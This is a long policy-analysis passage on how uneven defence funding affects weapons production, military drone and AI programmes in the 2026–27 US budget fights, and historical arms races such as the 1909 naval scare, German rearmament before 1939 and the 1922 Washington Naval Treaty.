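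The Navy's Tomahawk orders have been just as uneven, with a decade of small purchases before a much larger request for 2027. One-time money has also replaced some regular funding. In the 2026 request, regular funding for the Navy's weapons account was 31 per cent below the earlier plan, according to CBO, and reconciliation money filled most of the gap. A missile maker deciding whether to build a new plant can't count on that money coming again.

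Large orders can't quickly make up for earlier small ones. Imagine two countries that each order 3,000 missiles over ten years. One orders 300 every year, and its factory delivers all 3,000 by the end of the tenth year. The other orders 100 a year for eight years and then 1,100 a year for two. The small orders gave its manufacturer no reason to build capacity for more than, say, 150 a year, so by the end of the tenth year it has delivered only 1,100. If the large orders pay for a plant that can make 600 a year but takes three years to build, the last missile arrives near the end of year 14. If orders then drop back to 100 a year, five-sixths of the new plant's capacity will go unused.

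The company can anticipate that, so it has good reason not to build the plant without a long contract. Something similar happened to the whole American industry after the Cold War. In 1993 Deputy Defence Secretary William Perry told defence executives to merge or diversify, and the number of large aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five, according to CSIS. When demand returned in 2022, fewer companies were left to compete for it.

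### China, Europe and Russia

China's announced defence budget has none of these swings. It grew by 6.6 to 8.1 per cent every year from 2016 to 2025, and by 7.2 per cent in each year from 2023 to 2025. At 7.2 per cent a year, it would double in about ten years.

One explanation is that defence budgets follow the economy. Gentilucci compared China and the United States from 1989 to 2018 and found that China's military spending largely followed its GDP, while American spending did so only in part and depended more on strategic and political choices. China's link between spending and GDP may have weakened since. Its economy grew by roughly 4 to 5 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, while its military budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year.

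Even with such smooth growth, China's budget could be a response to the United States. If China's leaders decided years ago to match American forces in the western Pacific and planned steady increases to get there, rivalry would explain the whole buildup. A statistical test would still find no link with yearly changes in the US budget, because China's growth hardly varies. The announced figure also leaves out some military spending. AEI cites outside estimates of the true total that range from $309 billion to $711 billion, so large swings in missile purchases could go undetected.

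European governments were slow to raise defence spending in response to Russia, then raised it sharply. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO members agreed to move towards spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence, but by 2021 only about six of the 30 had reached it. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine led to much larger increases. In 2024 alone, military spending rose by 28 per cent in Germany, 31 per cent in Poland and 34 per cent in Sweden, according to GZERO Media's *The New Global Arms Race*. In June 2025, NATO set a target of 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core military needs and the rest for related spending such as roads and cyber defence.

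Europe's rearmament in response to Russia is probably the clearest recent case of countries arming because of a rival, but it doesn't much resemble Richardson's model, in which a country's military spending rises smoothly in response to its rival's. Europeans responded mainly to how Russia used the weapons it had, not to a rise in its budget. Pressure from Washington also contributed, and domestic politics determined how fast each country moved. Germany could borrow freely for defence only after its parliament loosened the constitutional limit on debt in March 2025.

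SIPRI estimated that Russia's wartime military spending rose by 38 per cent in 2024, to about 7 per cent of GDP. Much of this money pays soldiers, compensates families and replaces equipment lost in Ukraine, so it adds less to Russia's future strength than the same sum would in peacetime. The government's plan for 2026 slightly reduced the defence budget and raised value-added tax, which suggests that Russia was finding it hard to keep increasing spending each year, even during a war.

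### Is steady money well spent?

Steady funding should suit military AI. Targeting software requires spending every year, unlike a missile, which can be stored when budgets are tight. Staff have to label new images, retrain the program when an enemy changes its camouflage, and test each version before soldiers use it. An armed force that hires 200 engineers in a boom and lets half of them go two years later may lose the people who know how its system works.

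China's procurement scandals show that a steady defence budget does not guarantee that the money is well spent. In 2023 the leadership replaced the commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and the military's procurement office asked the public for evidence of corruption going back to 2017. Li Shangfu had run that office for most of that period before becoming defence minister. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled him and the previous defence minister for corruption. Bloomberg reported the same year that US intelligence had learned of Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silo lids that did not open properly.

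The purges also delayed purchases. SIPRI found that the arms revenues of the large Chinese companies it tracks fell by 10 per cent in 2024, even though China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent. It attributed the fall to contracts that the authorities had postponed or cancelled after corruption allegations. An investigation that freezes a contract has much the same effect on a drone or missile maker as an American budget fight.

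CNAS's *Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac* (2025) found that Pentagon spending on research and development has grown steadily since 2012, while spending on buying weapons has barely changed. In 2014 the Pentagon launched a plan to offset Chinese and Russian strengths with new technologies, including AI and autonomy. According to CNAS, many of the promised technologies had still not arrived by August 2025 because long development programmes never led to large purchases. Steady research funding may therefore improve AI capability without doing much to increase adoption or the number of systems fielded.

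### More weapons or higher prices?

A larger budget buys more weapons only if somebody can make them. If a government spends 60 per cent more on shells and the factories can make only 25 per cent more, the average price rises by 28 per cent. If output can't grow at all, the whole increase goes into higher prices.

European shell purchases after 2022 came close to that. In October 2023 Rob Bauer, the Dutch admiral who then chaired NATO's military committee, said that the price of a 155-millimetre shell had risen from €2,000 before the invasion to €8,000. At those prices, €100 million would have bought 50,000 shells before the invasion and 12,500 after the increase. Bauer's figure is probably near the top of the range, because prices depend on the type of shell and how soon the buyer needs it. He also had a reason to stress the problem, because he wanted private investors to finance more factories.

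The extra money eventually increased output. EU officials put European capacity at about 300,000 shells a year before the invasion and expected it to reach 2 million by the end of 2025. Higher prices helped pay for that expansion, but buyers paid much more in the first two years and got most of the additional shells later.

Company accounts give another rough check. At the German manufacturer Rheinmetall, the weapons and ammunition division earned an operating profit of about 20 per cent of its sales in 2022 and 28 per cent in 2024, while its sales nearly doubled. Part of the new money therefore went into profit instead of materials and labour. The profit margin would have risen somewhat even without higher prices, because a busy factory spreads its fixed costs over more shells.

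When a factory is at full capacity, a country can buy weapons abroad instead. Poland signed contracts for South Korean tanks and howitzers in August 2022, and the first arrived that December. South Korea could deliver so quickly because it had kept buying heavy weapons for its own army, so its production lines were still running. But this only works when another supplier has spare capacity, and none does for Patriot interceptors.

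NATO's spending targets don't distinguish between higher prices and higher output. A government that pays four times as much for the same shells moves as close to 3.5 per cent of GDP as one that buys four times as many. The risk of simply raising prices is probably smaller for drones and software, since workshops can expand within months, but a sudden rush to hire the same few AI engineers would raise their salaries before many more engineers became available.

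## What happens to military AI programmes when defence money stalls or surges?

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million the office had received the year before. The group had taken over the work of Replicator. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" whose staff test drones and control software alongside the companies that make them.

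Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other $53.6 billion depended on a $350 billion reconciliation bill, which Congress has not passed. Hurst said the Pentagon had put programmes in that bill to have more freedom in when it commits the money, to fund one-off increases, and to pay for technology that changes quickly. Breaking Defense called the choice a gamble because Democrats might win a chamber in the coming elections.

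### What the Pentagon asked for

The $53.6 billion appears under two names. One is "Drone Dominance", used in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). A much smaller programme that buys attack drones through the Gauntlet contests has the same name, but the $53.6 billion covers far more than attack drones.

| Part of the $53.6 billion | Amount | What it would pay for |
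|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.9 billion | Drones for use in the air, on land, at sea and under water |
| Counter-drone defences | $14.4 billion | Protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased depots, containers and transport to keep drones supplied under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software that lets drones work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Trained staff, exercises and maintenance |

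Less than a third of the money would buy drones, and only 8 per cent would go to the software that coordinates them. The overview also describes the sum as a multi-year investment, so comparing all of it with another country's annual spending is misleading.

The same bill included $46 billion for AI infrastructure, mostly computing centres, $2.4 billion for a secret programme called "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and $500 million for projects such as AI-written intelligence reports. With the drone money, these lines add up to $102.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service also lists $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". Adding this to the total would probably count the same money twice, because the $46 billion line is the only AI line large enough to contain it.

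The bill also included $47 billion for munitions, of which $1.6 billion was for cheap cruise missiles. A separate request to pay for the Iran war may cover some of the same weapons.

### Where the money went in 2026

Senate appropriators warned in June that relying on reconciliation was "a terrible risk" (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). Later that month, the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group, the amount in the regular request. The Senate's draft defence policy bill would limit the group's funds until the Pentagon delivered reports that Congress had demanded in earlier years.

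On 1 September the House passed the stopgap that runs to 11 December (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*). About a week later Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who works on the Pentagon's drone effort, said he did not know whether the group would get the full $53.6 billion. He worried most that it would get nothing and lose momentum.

The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections on 3 November made a reconciliation bill even less likely. McDougall (2026) reported in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that the expected new chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion. The current Republican chair, Mike Rogers, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller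 bill would have to cover the shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran.

Reuters' *US defense chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026) reported that Hegseth was still urging Congress on 5 December to provide the full $1.5 trillion that Trump wants for defence. But the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that weekend that the $350 billion bill would not happen. He suggested seeking the money in two parts, one before the new Congress and one after.

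*Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that by 7 December the House and Senate had not agreed on how to keep the government open. House Republican leaders wanted another stopgap bill to fund it until 19 March. Senate leaders wanted a larger package, and many Democrats wanted it to bar offensive operations against Iran unless Congress approved them.

### What the Senate bill gives autonomy

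In November the Senate Appropriations Committee published a bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, shows how unevenly the committee treated the Pentagon's priorities, which include Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States.

| Programme | Requested as one-time money | Regular money in the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
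| New multiyear missile contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Golden Dome | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6 billion | $3 billion |

The missile contracts keep 93 per cent of the requested money, and the group keeps about 6 per cent. The summary calls the $3 billion "additional" without saying whether it includes the $1 billion in the regular request, so the total could be $3 billion or $4 billion. The committee also spread its drone money across the military services, which may give the group less control over that money.

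The bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including $3 billion for the group and $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones.

AI infrastructure probably does badly too. The missile contracts, Golden Dome, the group and $5.7 billion for the Joint Strike Fighter account for nearly $59 billion of the $69 billion. That leaves at most about $10 billion for everything else the committee moved, and the AI infrastructure request alone was $46 billion.

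The surge has shrunk, but the programme would still grow fast if either bill became law. The group would have 13 to 18 times as much money as in 2026, or more than four times as much with the House committee's $1 billion.

The committee added about $92 billion to its priorities while keeping the total almost exactly as requested, so it must have cut about the same amount from other programmes. It did this partly by paying for several warships in instalments, which frees money for missiles in 2027 but leaves more of the ships' cost for later years.

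### Why a stopgap hurts young programmes most

When a stopgap budget holds spending at last year's rate, fast-growing programmes lose far more of their planned funding than established ones. For example, a missile programme that received $1 billion last year and expects $1.05 billion this year would lose less than 5 per cent of its planned budget under a full-year stopgap. If the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group expects $3 billion and stays at $226 million, it would lose 92 per cent.

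At last year's rate, the group can spend about $45 million between 1 October and 11 December. If Congress extends the stopgap to 19 March, the figure rises to about $105 million. At the rate in the Senate bill, it would have been $1.4 billion.

A continuing resolution can hold funding at the old rate for a whole year. This happened to the US military for the first time in fiscal 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of that committee, as saying in November that he heard nobody talking about finishing the regular spending bills, only about a stopgap until February or March.

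The ban on new starts adds to the problem. Because the group existed last year, it can continue its current work, but it may not be able to start a project it thought of in the spring. The ban affects an old missile programme less, since it has few new projects to start.

Delay also harms drones more than missiles, because drones go out of date sooner. At the 10 per cent monthly risk used in the earlier stockpile example, a delay from October to 19 March gives an enemy about a 45 per cent chance of finding a way to defeat a drone model before the Pentagon can order it. A Tomahawk ordered five months late will arrive five months late, but it will probably work as well as one ordered on time.

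On 23 November the White House asked Congress to write exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes into the next stopgap funding bill. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, reports that the requests include missiles, counter-drone systems, submarines, a new battleship and $5 billion for Golden Dome. The article mentions no request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, although the White House said more Pentagon requests would follow.

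If Congress protects counter-drone programmes and leaves other drone work funded at the old rate, it will be useful to compare the two in 2027. Both kinds of programme are young and rely on similar technology, so a gap between their deliveries would be decent evidence of how much stopgap funding holds programmes back. The evidence would be imperfect, because Congress is more likely to protect programmes that it already expects to do well.

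### One-time money can help, but it runs out

Reconciliation money can protect a programme from a stopgap budget for a while. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, warned in September that work could halt in October without new funding. Work did not halt, and in November his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said the project was still moving because it was using one-time money that the Pentagon had already committed (Minadeo, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). The small attack drones from the Gauntlet contests are similarly protected because Congress funded them through the 2025 reconciliation law.

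Guetlein's warning is a reason to discount Marks's a little, since officials have an incentive to predict disaster while Congress is deciding on their budgets. But Golden Dome's reserve funding will run out, and a stopgap budget doesn't replenish it. The White House told Congress that without the $5 billion exception, the project could not continue production that the 2025 law had started.

One-time money can also move slowly. Half of the money from the 2025 law was still uncommitted after almost a year. The law's form may be partly to blame. The Congressional Research Service notes that it funded both broad purposes and specific weapons without the usual statement tying each sum to a budget line. Officials had to settle some of those details before anyone could sign a contract.

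Some of the delay may have been deliberate. Hurst wanted the freedom to wait. Waiting can make sense when next year's drones will be better, but less so for anyone who expects a war over Taiwan in 2027.

The Senate appropriators argue that only steady annual funding will fix these problems. They also have an institutional reason to dislike reconciliation bills, because the armed services committees write the defence part and the appropriators lose control of the money. Their argument is still a good one for funding staff and factories.

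### Why missiles come before drones when money is short

The same uncertain bill was meant to pay for replacing the missiles used up in the Iran war and for the drones meant to supplement them. It covered 92 per cent of the PAC-3 MSE interceptors in the 2027 request (2,936 of 3,203) and 97 per cent of the THAAD interceptors (830 of 857). When the bill stalled, supporters of missiles and supporters of autonomy had to look for money in the same regular budget.

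In September Hurst named autonomous warfare, space and the long-term missile contracts among the Pentagon's priorities, without choosing between them, according to Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026). He said the Pentagon would work with Congress to move important programmes into the regular budget, which would mean cutting others or postponing them to 2028.

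By December Hurst had made a more specific public request, saying the Pentagon needed $45 billion for munitions as part of a year-end deal. The money would both replenish and expand stocks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Hegseth presses Congress for funding as Pentagon identifies $45 billion munitions gap* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The $45 billion is probably mostly for the same missiles as the $47 billion in the April request, so the two sums should not be added.

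Missiles have several advantages in the competition for funding. The shortage is easy to explain to Congress, allies are waiting for deliveries, and the contracts carry penalties. According to the White House, the Army and Navy could owe a cancellation charge of up to $4.4 billion if Congress does not fund Tomahawk production by June 2027. That is more than the Senate bill gives the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Cutting a drone programme before its contracts are signed carries no comparable penalty.

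The advantage could last for years, because a multiyear contract commits the Pentagon to buying missiles in later budgets too. Senate appropriators warn that without enough regular funding, such contracts lock up "increasing shares of total budget authority" and make it harder to adapt. If budgets then fall under a Democratic House, drones and software will have to absorb more of the cuts, because the Pentagon can cancel them more cheaply.

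Cheap cruise missiles have done better than drones in the Senate's defence bills. The Senate spending bill sets aside $1.9 billion for new munitions, most of them low-cost missiles. The Senate Armed Services Committee would authorise $1.43 billion for the air-launched FAMM missile, about 50% more than the Pentagon requested. Appropriators seem willing to pay for cheap weapons when they look like munitions. Because these missiles can work with little AI, the budget squeeze favours large numbers of cheap precision weapons more than autonomy.

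### A new command without its start-up money

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable that the command's planning team, led by Owen West, issued on 30 November. The team plans to send Trump the choice of commander by 7 January and have the command begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

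The plan needs a law, and Congress may be willing to pass one. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that the Senate's defence policy bill would create such a command. If Congress does not pass a law, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

Funding problems could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command. Its start-up funds were supposed to come from the reconciliation bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). The command could open on time with a general and a small staff but few drones or trained units.

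The plan's provision for robotics career fields is useful even without much money. The memo required the plan's drafters to give the services direction on these fields by 4 December. Such careers could help adoption, because a soldier who has learned to operate autonomous drones could stay in that work instead of moving to an unrelated job at the next posting.

### Could the Pentagon absorb a surge?

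If Congress had approved the full $53.6 billion, the Pentagon would have had to test far more systems with fewer independent evaluators. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth said it duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

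The cut reduced the number of people who check the services' plans and results and have no stake in the programme. The office oversaw more than 200 programmes at the time, so each remaining employee would have over four to watch instead of about two. The services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut didn't close the test ranges.

When funding grows faster than testing capacity, new systems have to wait to be tested. Suppose testers can examine 20 systems a year and normally receive 15. If a surge in funding raises that to 60, 80 systems will be waiting after two years, and the last of them will wait another four years. Officials would then be under pressure to shorten the tests or skip them. Hiring more testers would help, but they need training, and one-time money may run out soon after they become useful.

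None of the five parts of the $53.6 billion request is for independent testing. The part for collaborative autonomy pays for operators to test the software on real drones while it is still being developed. This is a sensible way to find faults early, but a less reliable way to decide whether a weapon is ready, because the people running the trials also want the programme to succeed.

The $4.3 billion for training and staff was meant to help units absorb the new drones. If the Pentagon divided the Senate's $3 billion in the same proportions as the original request, only about $240 million would go to training and staff. It could protect training by buying fewer drones, but the programme would then look worse if judged by the number delivered.

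The US Navy has had accidents with drone boats while hurrying to build a fleet of them. In August 2025 Reuters reported on two off California. In one, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it and jumped over its deck. In the other, a drone boat being towed suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. But both accidents happened during tests, which are meant to reveal faults before the boats are used in war.

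An older case shows the danger of giving automation to crews who don't understand its limits, a problem that more money for launchers would not have fixed. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

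### Is slow review the greater danger?

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth argues the opposite, that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfect AI. This argument is strongest for small attack drones. During a year-long review, soldiers may die for lack of a drone, and the enemy may learn to jam it before it is approved. A $5,000 drone that misses also wastes little money, and its operator can report the fault that evening.

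Testing this way works for common faults but not for rare, dangerous ones. If a weapon completes n trials without a dangerous failure, its true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The second Gauntlet made 1,858 flights with 23 models, or about 81 flights per model. Even if none had failed dangerously, the results for a single model could not rule out a failure rate of one in 27 flights. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flights without a dangerous failure.

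A dangerous failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 200 failures among 200,000 drones. That may be acceptable in a war if the drones crash in empty fields, but probably not if the software attacks friendly vehicles or ambulances. A major software update can also make earlier flights a poor guide to how often the new version will fail, so testers may have to start again.

The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons already set different review rules for different weapons. It required senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempted others, such as some defences against incoming missiles, and let the deputy defence secretary waive the review in an urgent case. The Pentagon could speed up most of what it is buying by giving cheap drones that a person aims a shorter review than weapons that choose their own targets.

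Faster review would not shorten the delay in Congress. If the House's stopgap becomes law, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group cannot receive its larger budget until five and a half months into the fiscal year, and there will not be many new drones to test before then.

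## What happened in earlier arms races when states hit industrial or fiscal limits?

Older arms races are more useful for studying how a shortage of money affects a competition over 10 or 20 years than the stalled drone budget of 2026, which is too recent. The outcomes of those races are known, and historians have debated the causes for decades.

### Britain, Germany and the naval scare of 1909

From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to challenge Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, aimed for two capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers, which were faster but more lightly armoured) for every three British ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and guns made all earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's own.

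Tirpitz recalled in his memoirs, excerpted as *England and the German Fleet* (1920), that the British at first counted on Germany's limited budget to keep it from building a first-class fleet. They also counted on their own shipyards, which could build more ships than anyone else's, and faster.

A dreadnought's heavy guns and the rotating mountings that carried them took longer to make than any other part, so a country's output depended more on its gun factories than on its shipyards. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how British naval attachés watched the arms maker Krupp spend more than 28 million marks on expanding its works at Essen between 1903 and 1908. In July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that the supply of guns and mountings would soon no longer limit German battleship construction. He thought Germany could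 then start eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. That May, the Admiralty had estimated that Britain could build at most six a year, delivering each in two years.

The capacity alone didn't cause a panic, because Germany might never use it. But in the autumn, Britain received reports that Germany had promised contracts for two ships months ahead of the published timetable. Trevor Dawson, an executive at the British arms maker Vickers who also spied for the Admiralty, saw workers at a Danzig shipyard building a battleship that Germany was not due to order until April. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It now feared Germany would have 17, or even 21, against Britain's 18. Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908, and in 1909 the government agreed to build eight.

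Germany had only ten dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It had placed contracts early, as reported, and Tirpitz admitted this to the German parliament in March 1909. But the ships weren't finished early, because German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build each one. The British Admiralty had been watching the guns and had largely missed the delays in armour plate, which came from a cartel that rarely delivered on time.

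The error about building time mattered a great deal. If each country had ordered its maximum every April from 1909, Britain would have finished 18 ships by October 1913. Germany would have finished 24 if it built eight a year in 30 months each, as Slade thought possible, but only 16 if each took 36 to 40 months.

So the British built up their forces because they expected a limit on German production to end, but Germany still faced another limit that the British couldn't see.

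Historians have long argued about whether the Admiralty believed its own warnings. David Lloyd George, who as chancellor had to find the money, called the evidence "contractors' gossip". Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* draws attention to H. H. Mulliner, the manager of an ordnance company, who reported Krupp's expansion and stood to gain from British orders. Seligmann answers that the Admiralty distrusted Mulliner for that reason and had better sources. One of them was Dawson, whose company also stood to gain, so Seligmann's answer is incomplete. But the naval attaché had no such interest, and Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had built his career on cutting defence spending, so it is hard to see why he would have risked his job for a story he didn't believe.

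### How German finance slowed the naval race

Germany's national government had no tax on wealth until 1913. It relied on taxes on consumption and borrowed to pay for half of its new dreadnoughts, according to 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. The naval budget rose from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909. Chancellor Bülow tried to pay for some of this with an inheritance tax, but big landowners defeated it, which was one reason he resigned. Britain already had an income tax, and its "People's Budget" of 1909 raised more from the rich, though only after a constitutional crisis.

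The German navy also had to compete with the army for funding. Russia was rebuilding its forces after losing a war to Japan, and war broke out in the Balkans in 1912. German army spending rose by 67 per cent between 1911 and 1913.

| Spending in 1913 | Army | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | £78.3 million | £23.8 million |
| Britain | £28.3 million | £48.8 million |

Adolf Wermuth, the head of the German treasury, repeatedly opposed the navy secretary, Tirpitz, because he thought Germany couldn't afford both a supreme army and a navy to rival Britain's, according to The Press' *Differed with Secretary of Admiralty* (1912). The Reichstag turned back to the army in 1912, according to Weir's *The Origins of German Seapower* (1982). The 1913 army bill cost 895 million marks up front and another 184 million a year, and was the largest military spending bill in German history, according to Mental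 Floss' *WWI Centennial Arms Race Shifts High Gear*. German shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent after 1911. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

Money probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. A German law of 1908 had already scheduled a drop from four new capital ships a year to two from 1912, and a law passed in 1912 reversed only part of that cut. In reports edited by Seligmann (2024) in *Britannia Victorious?*, the British attaché in Berlin attributed the slowdown to Britain's evident determination to stay ahead, which had discredited the supporters of a larger German fleet. His explanation overlaps with the financial one, since each additional British ship made catching up more expensive.

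Total German military spending did not fall. The naval race slowed, but the arms race on land sped up as the German, French and Russian armies all expanded. By October 1913 Tirpitz was writing that his fleet policy might have been in vain and that Germany might have to gamble on a war. *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* argues that German leaders' belief that they could not win the arms race against their neighbours on the continent pushed Germany into war in 1914. If so, a budget limit slowed one arms race and helped to start the war. The naval race mattered less to that decision because Britain had already won it.

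Some historians of the Royal Navy doubt that the race with Germany was as central to British shipbuilding as it looks, because Britain also built ships to defend its empire against France and Russia. Their argument is good for the years before 1906 but weaker for 1909, when McKenna and the admirals cited German shipbuilding to justify the eight ships.

### Steel, currency and the German decision for war in 1939

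Nazi Germany rearmed faster than any capitalist country had attempted to in peacetime. Military spending rose from 1 per cent of national output in 1933 to 10 per cent in 1935 and 20 per cent in 1938, according to *Hitler's American dream*, a Times Higher Education review of Adam Tooze's economic history of the Third Reich. In August 1936 Hitler demanded that the army and the economy be ready for war within four years.

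Germany's rearmament plan soon ran short of steel. The country imported much of its iron ore, along with copper, oil and rubber, and paid for them with foreign currency earned from exports such as machinery, which also required steel. Steel used for shells could not be used for exports, so faster rearmament in one year could mean less ore in the next. Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* that German weapons production rose and fell closely with the army's supply of steel.

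The German government began rationing steel in 1937. Annexing Austria in March 1938 brought in gold and foreign currency, but this eased the strain for only months. By the end of the year, the government had to cut back its rearmament plans, as Raritania (2017) also notes. The armed forces received much less steel for 1939 than they had asked for. Ammunition was easy to cut, as it has often been in the United States. When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, its army had enough ammunition for only a few weeks of heavy fighting.

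Tooze thinks Germany's shortages, including of ammunition, favoured going to war early over waiting. Germany had started rearming before its rivals and was ahead in 1939, but Britain and France were now rearming fast and could buy from American factories. Germany couldn't speed up much further without more steel and foreign currency, so its lead would shrink every year. It could hope to gain ore, oil and labour by conquest. The pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 removed the immediate danger of a war on two fronts and opened a supply of raw materials that a British blockade could not cut off.

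General Friedrich Fromm, who managed the German army's equipment, warned in 1936 that once the buildup was complete, Germany would have to either use the army soon or reduce it, because the economy could not sustain arms orders at that level. In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its relative strength would decline after that.

But those dates are several years after 1939. In January 1939 Hitler also gave priority to a huge fleet that would not be ready until the mid-1940s, which is hard to reconcile with expecting to fight Britain within months. Richard Overy, another leading historian of the Nazi economy, has long argued that Germany faced no economic crisis in 1939 severe enough to force a war, and that Hitler expected a short war with Poland alone. Overy's review, *Counting the Cost*, nevertheless calls Tooze's book "powerful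 and provocative". In *Harold James on Tooze*, James (2020) sides with Tooze and says that Tooze demolishes almost all of Overy's interpretations.

James also says that Tooze rejects Alan Milward's older theory that Germany planned for short wars because shortages kept it from mobilising its economy for a long one. Tooze finds no such strategy in 1939 or 1940, when Germany was already mobilising heavily, though he accepts that the 1941 attack on the Soviet Union had elements of it.

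Germany's shortage of foreign currency may have been partly a policy choice. Germany could have devalued its own currency, which might have brought in more foreign money by making its exports cheaper. Tooze says the government feared that devaluation would make Germany's foreign debts more expensive to repay, but Germany stopped many of those payments in 1934 anyway.

Steel allocations and production figures provide strong evidence that shortages slowed German rearmament. The evidence that shortages determined when the war began is weaker, because it depends on Hitler's motives, and he also had an ideology of conquest and had seen Britain and France back down over Czechoslovakia in 1938.

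### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large battleship programmes but were reluctant to pay for them. Japanese naval spending rose from 83 million yen in 1914 to 484 million in 1921, about a third of the national budget, according to Navy General Board. Public donations helped pay for the battleship *Mutsu*. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, and even newspapers that usually supported the navy demanded cuts. In the United States, Warren Harding had won the presidency on a promise to spend less.

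The three countries, with France and Italy, signed a treaty in Washington in February 1922. One aim, according to the preamble quoted by StMU Research Scholars, was to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament". The treaty limited total battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain and 3 for Japan, with less for France and Italy. Under the treaty, the countries also stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years and scrapped many existing and half-built ships.

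Tight budgets made a limit attractive, but Japan had another reason to accept a smaller fleet than the Americans. The head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that a treaty would hold down the US fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The American economy was many times larger than Japan's, so in an unlimited race Japan would probably have ended up with much less than three-fifths of the US total. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) gives a contemporary's view that without a limit, naval spending might have driven Japan to revolt, or to an early war to justify the expense.

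American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic messages and knew that its government would accept the 5:3 ratio if pressed. The countries came to the conference for financial reasons, but bargaining power and espionage influenced the terms.

### Where the naval money went after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Washington Naval Treaty*), but it did limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons and guns of no more than eight inches. Naval Gazing (2018) says the figure was based on an existing British class. It soon became standard for navies to build "treaty cruisers" right up to the limit. *Warships After Washington* (Pen & Sword Books) says the treaty also influenced the development of very large destroyers and submarines.

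Aircraft carriers are the most direct example of how the Washington Naval Treaty redirected naval construction. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of carriers each and Japan 81,000, and it let them convert some of the big ships they would otherwise have had to scrap. The US carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and Japan's *Akagi* had all begun as battle cruisers. The treaty therefore gave navies large carriers when many admirals still thought of aircraft as scouts for battleships.

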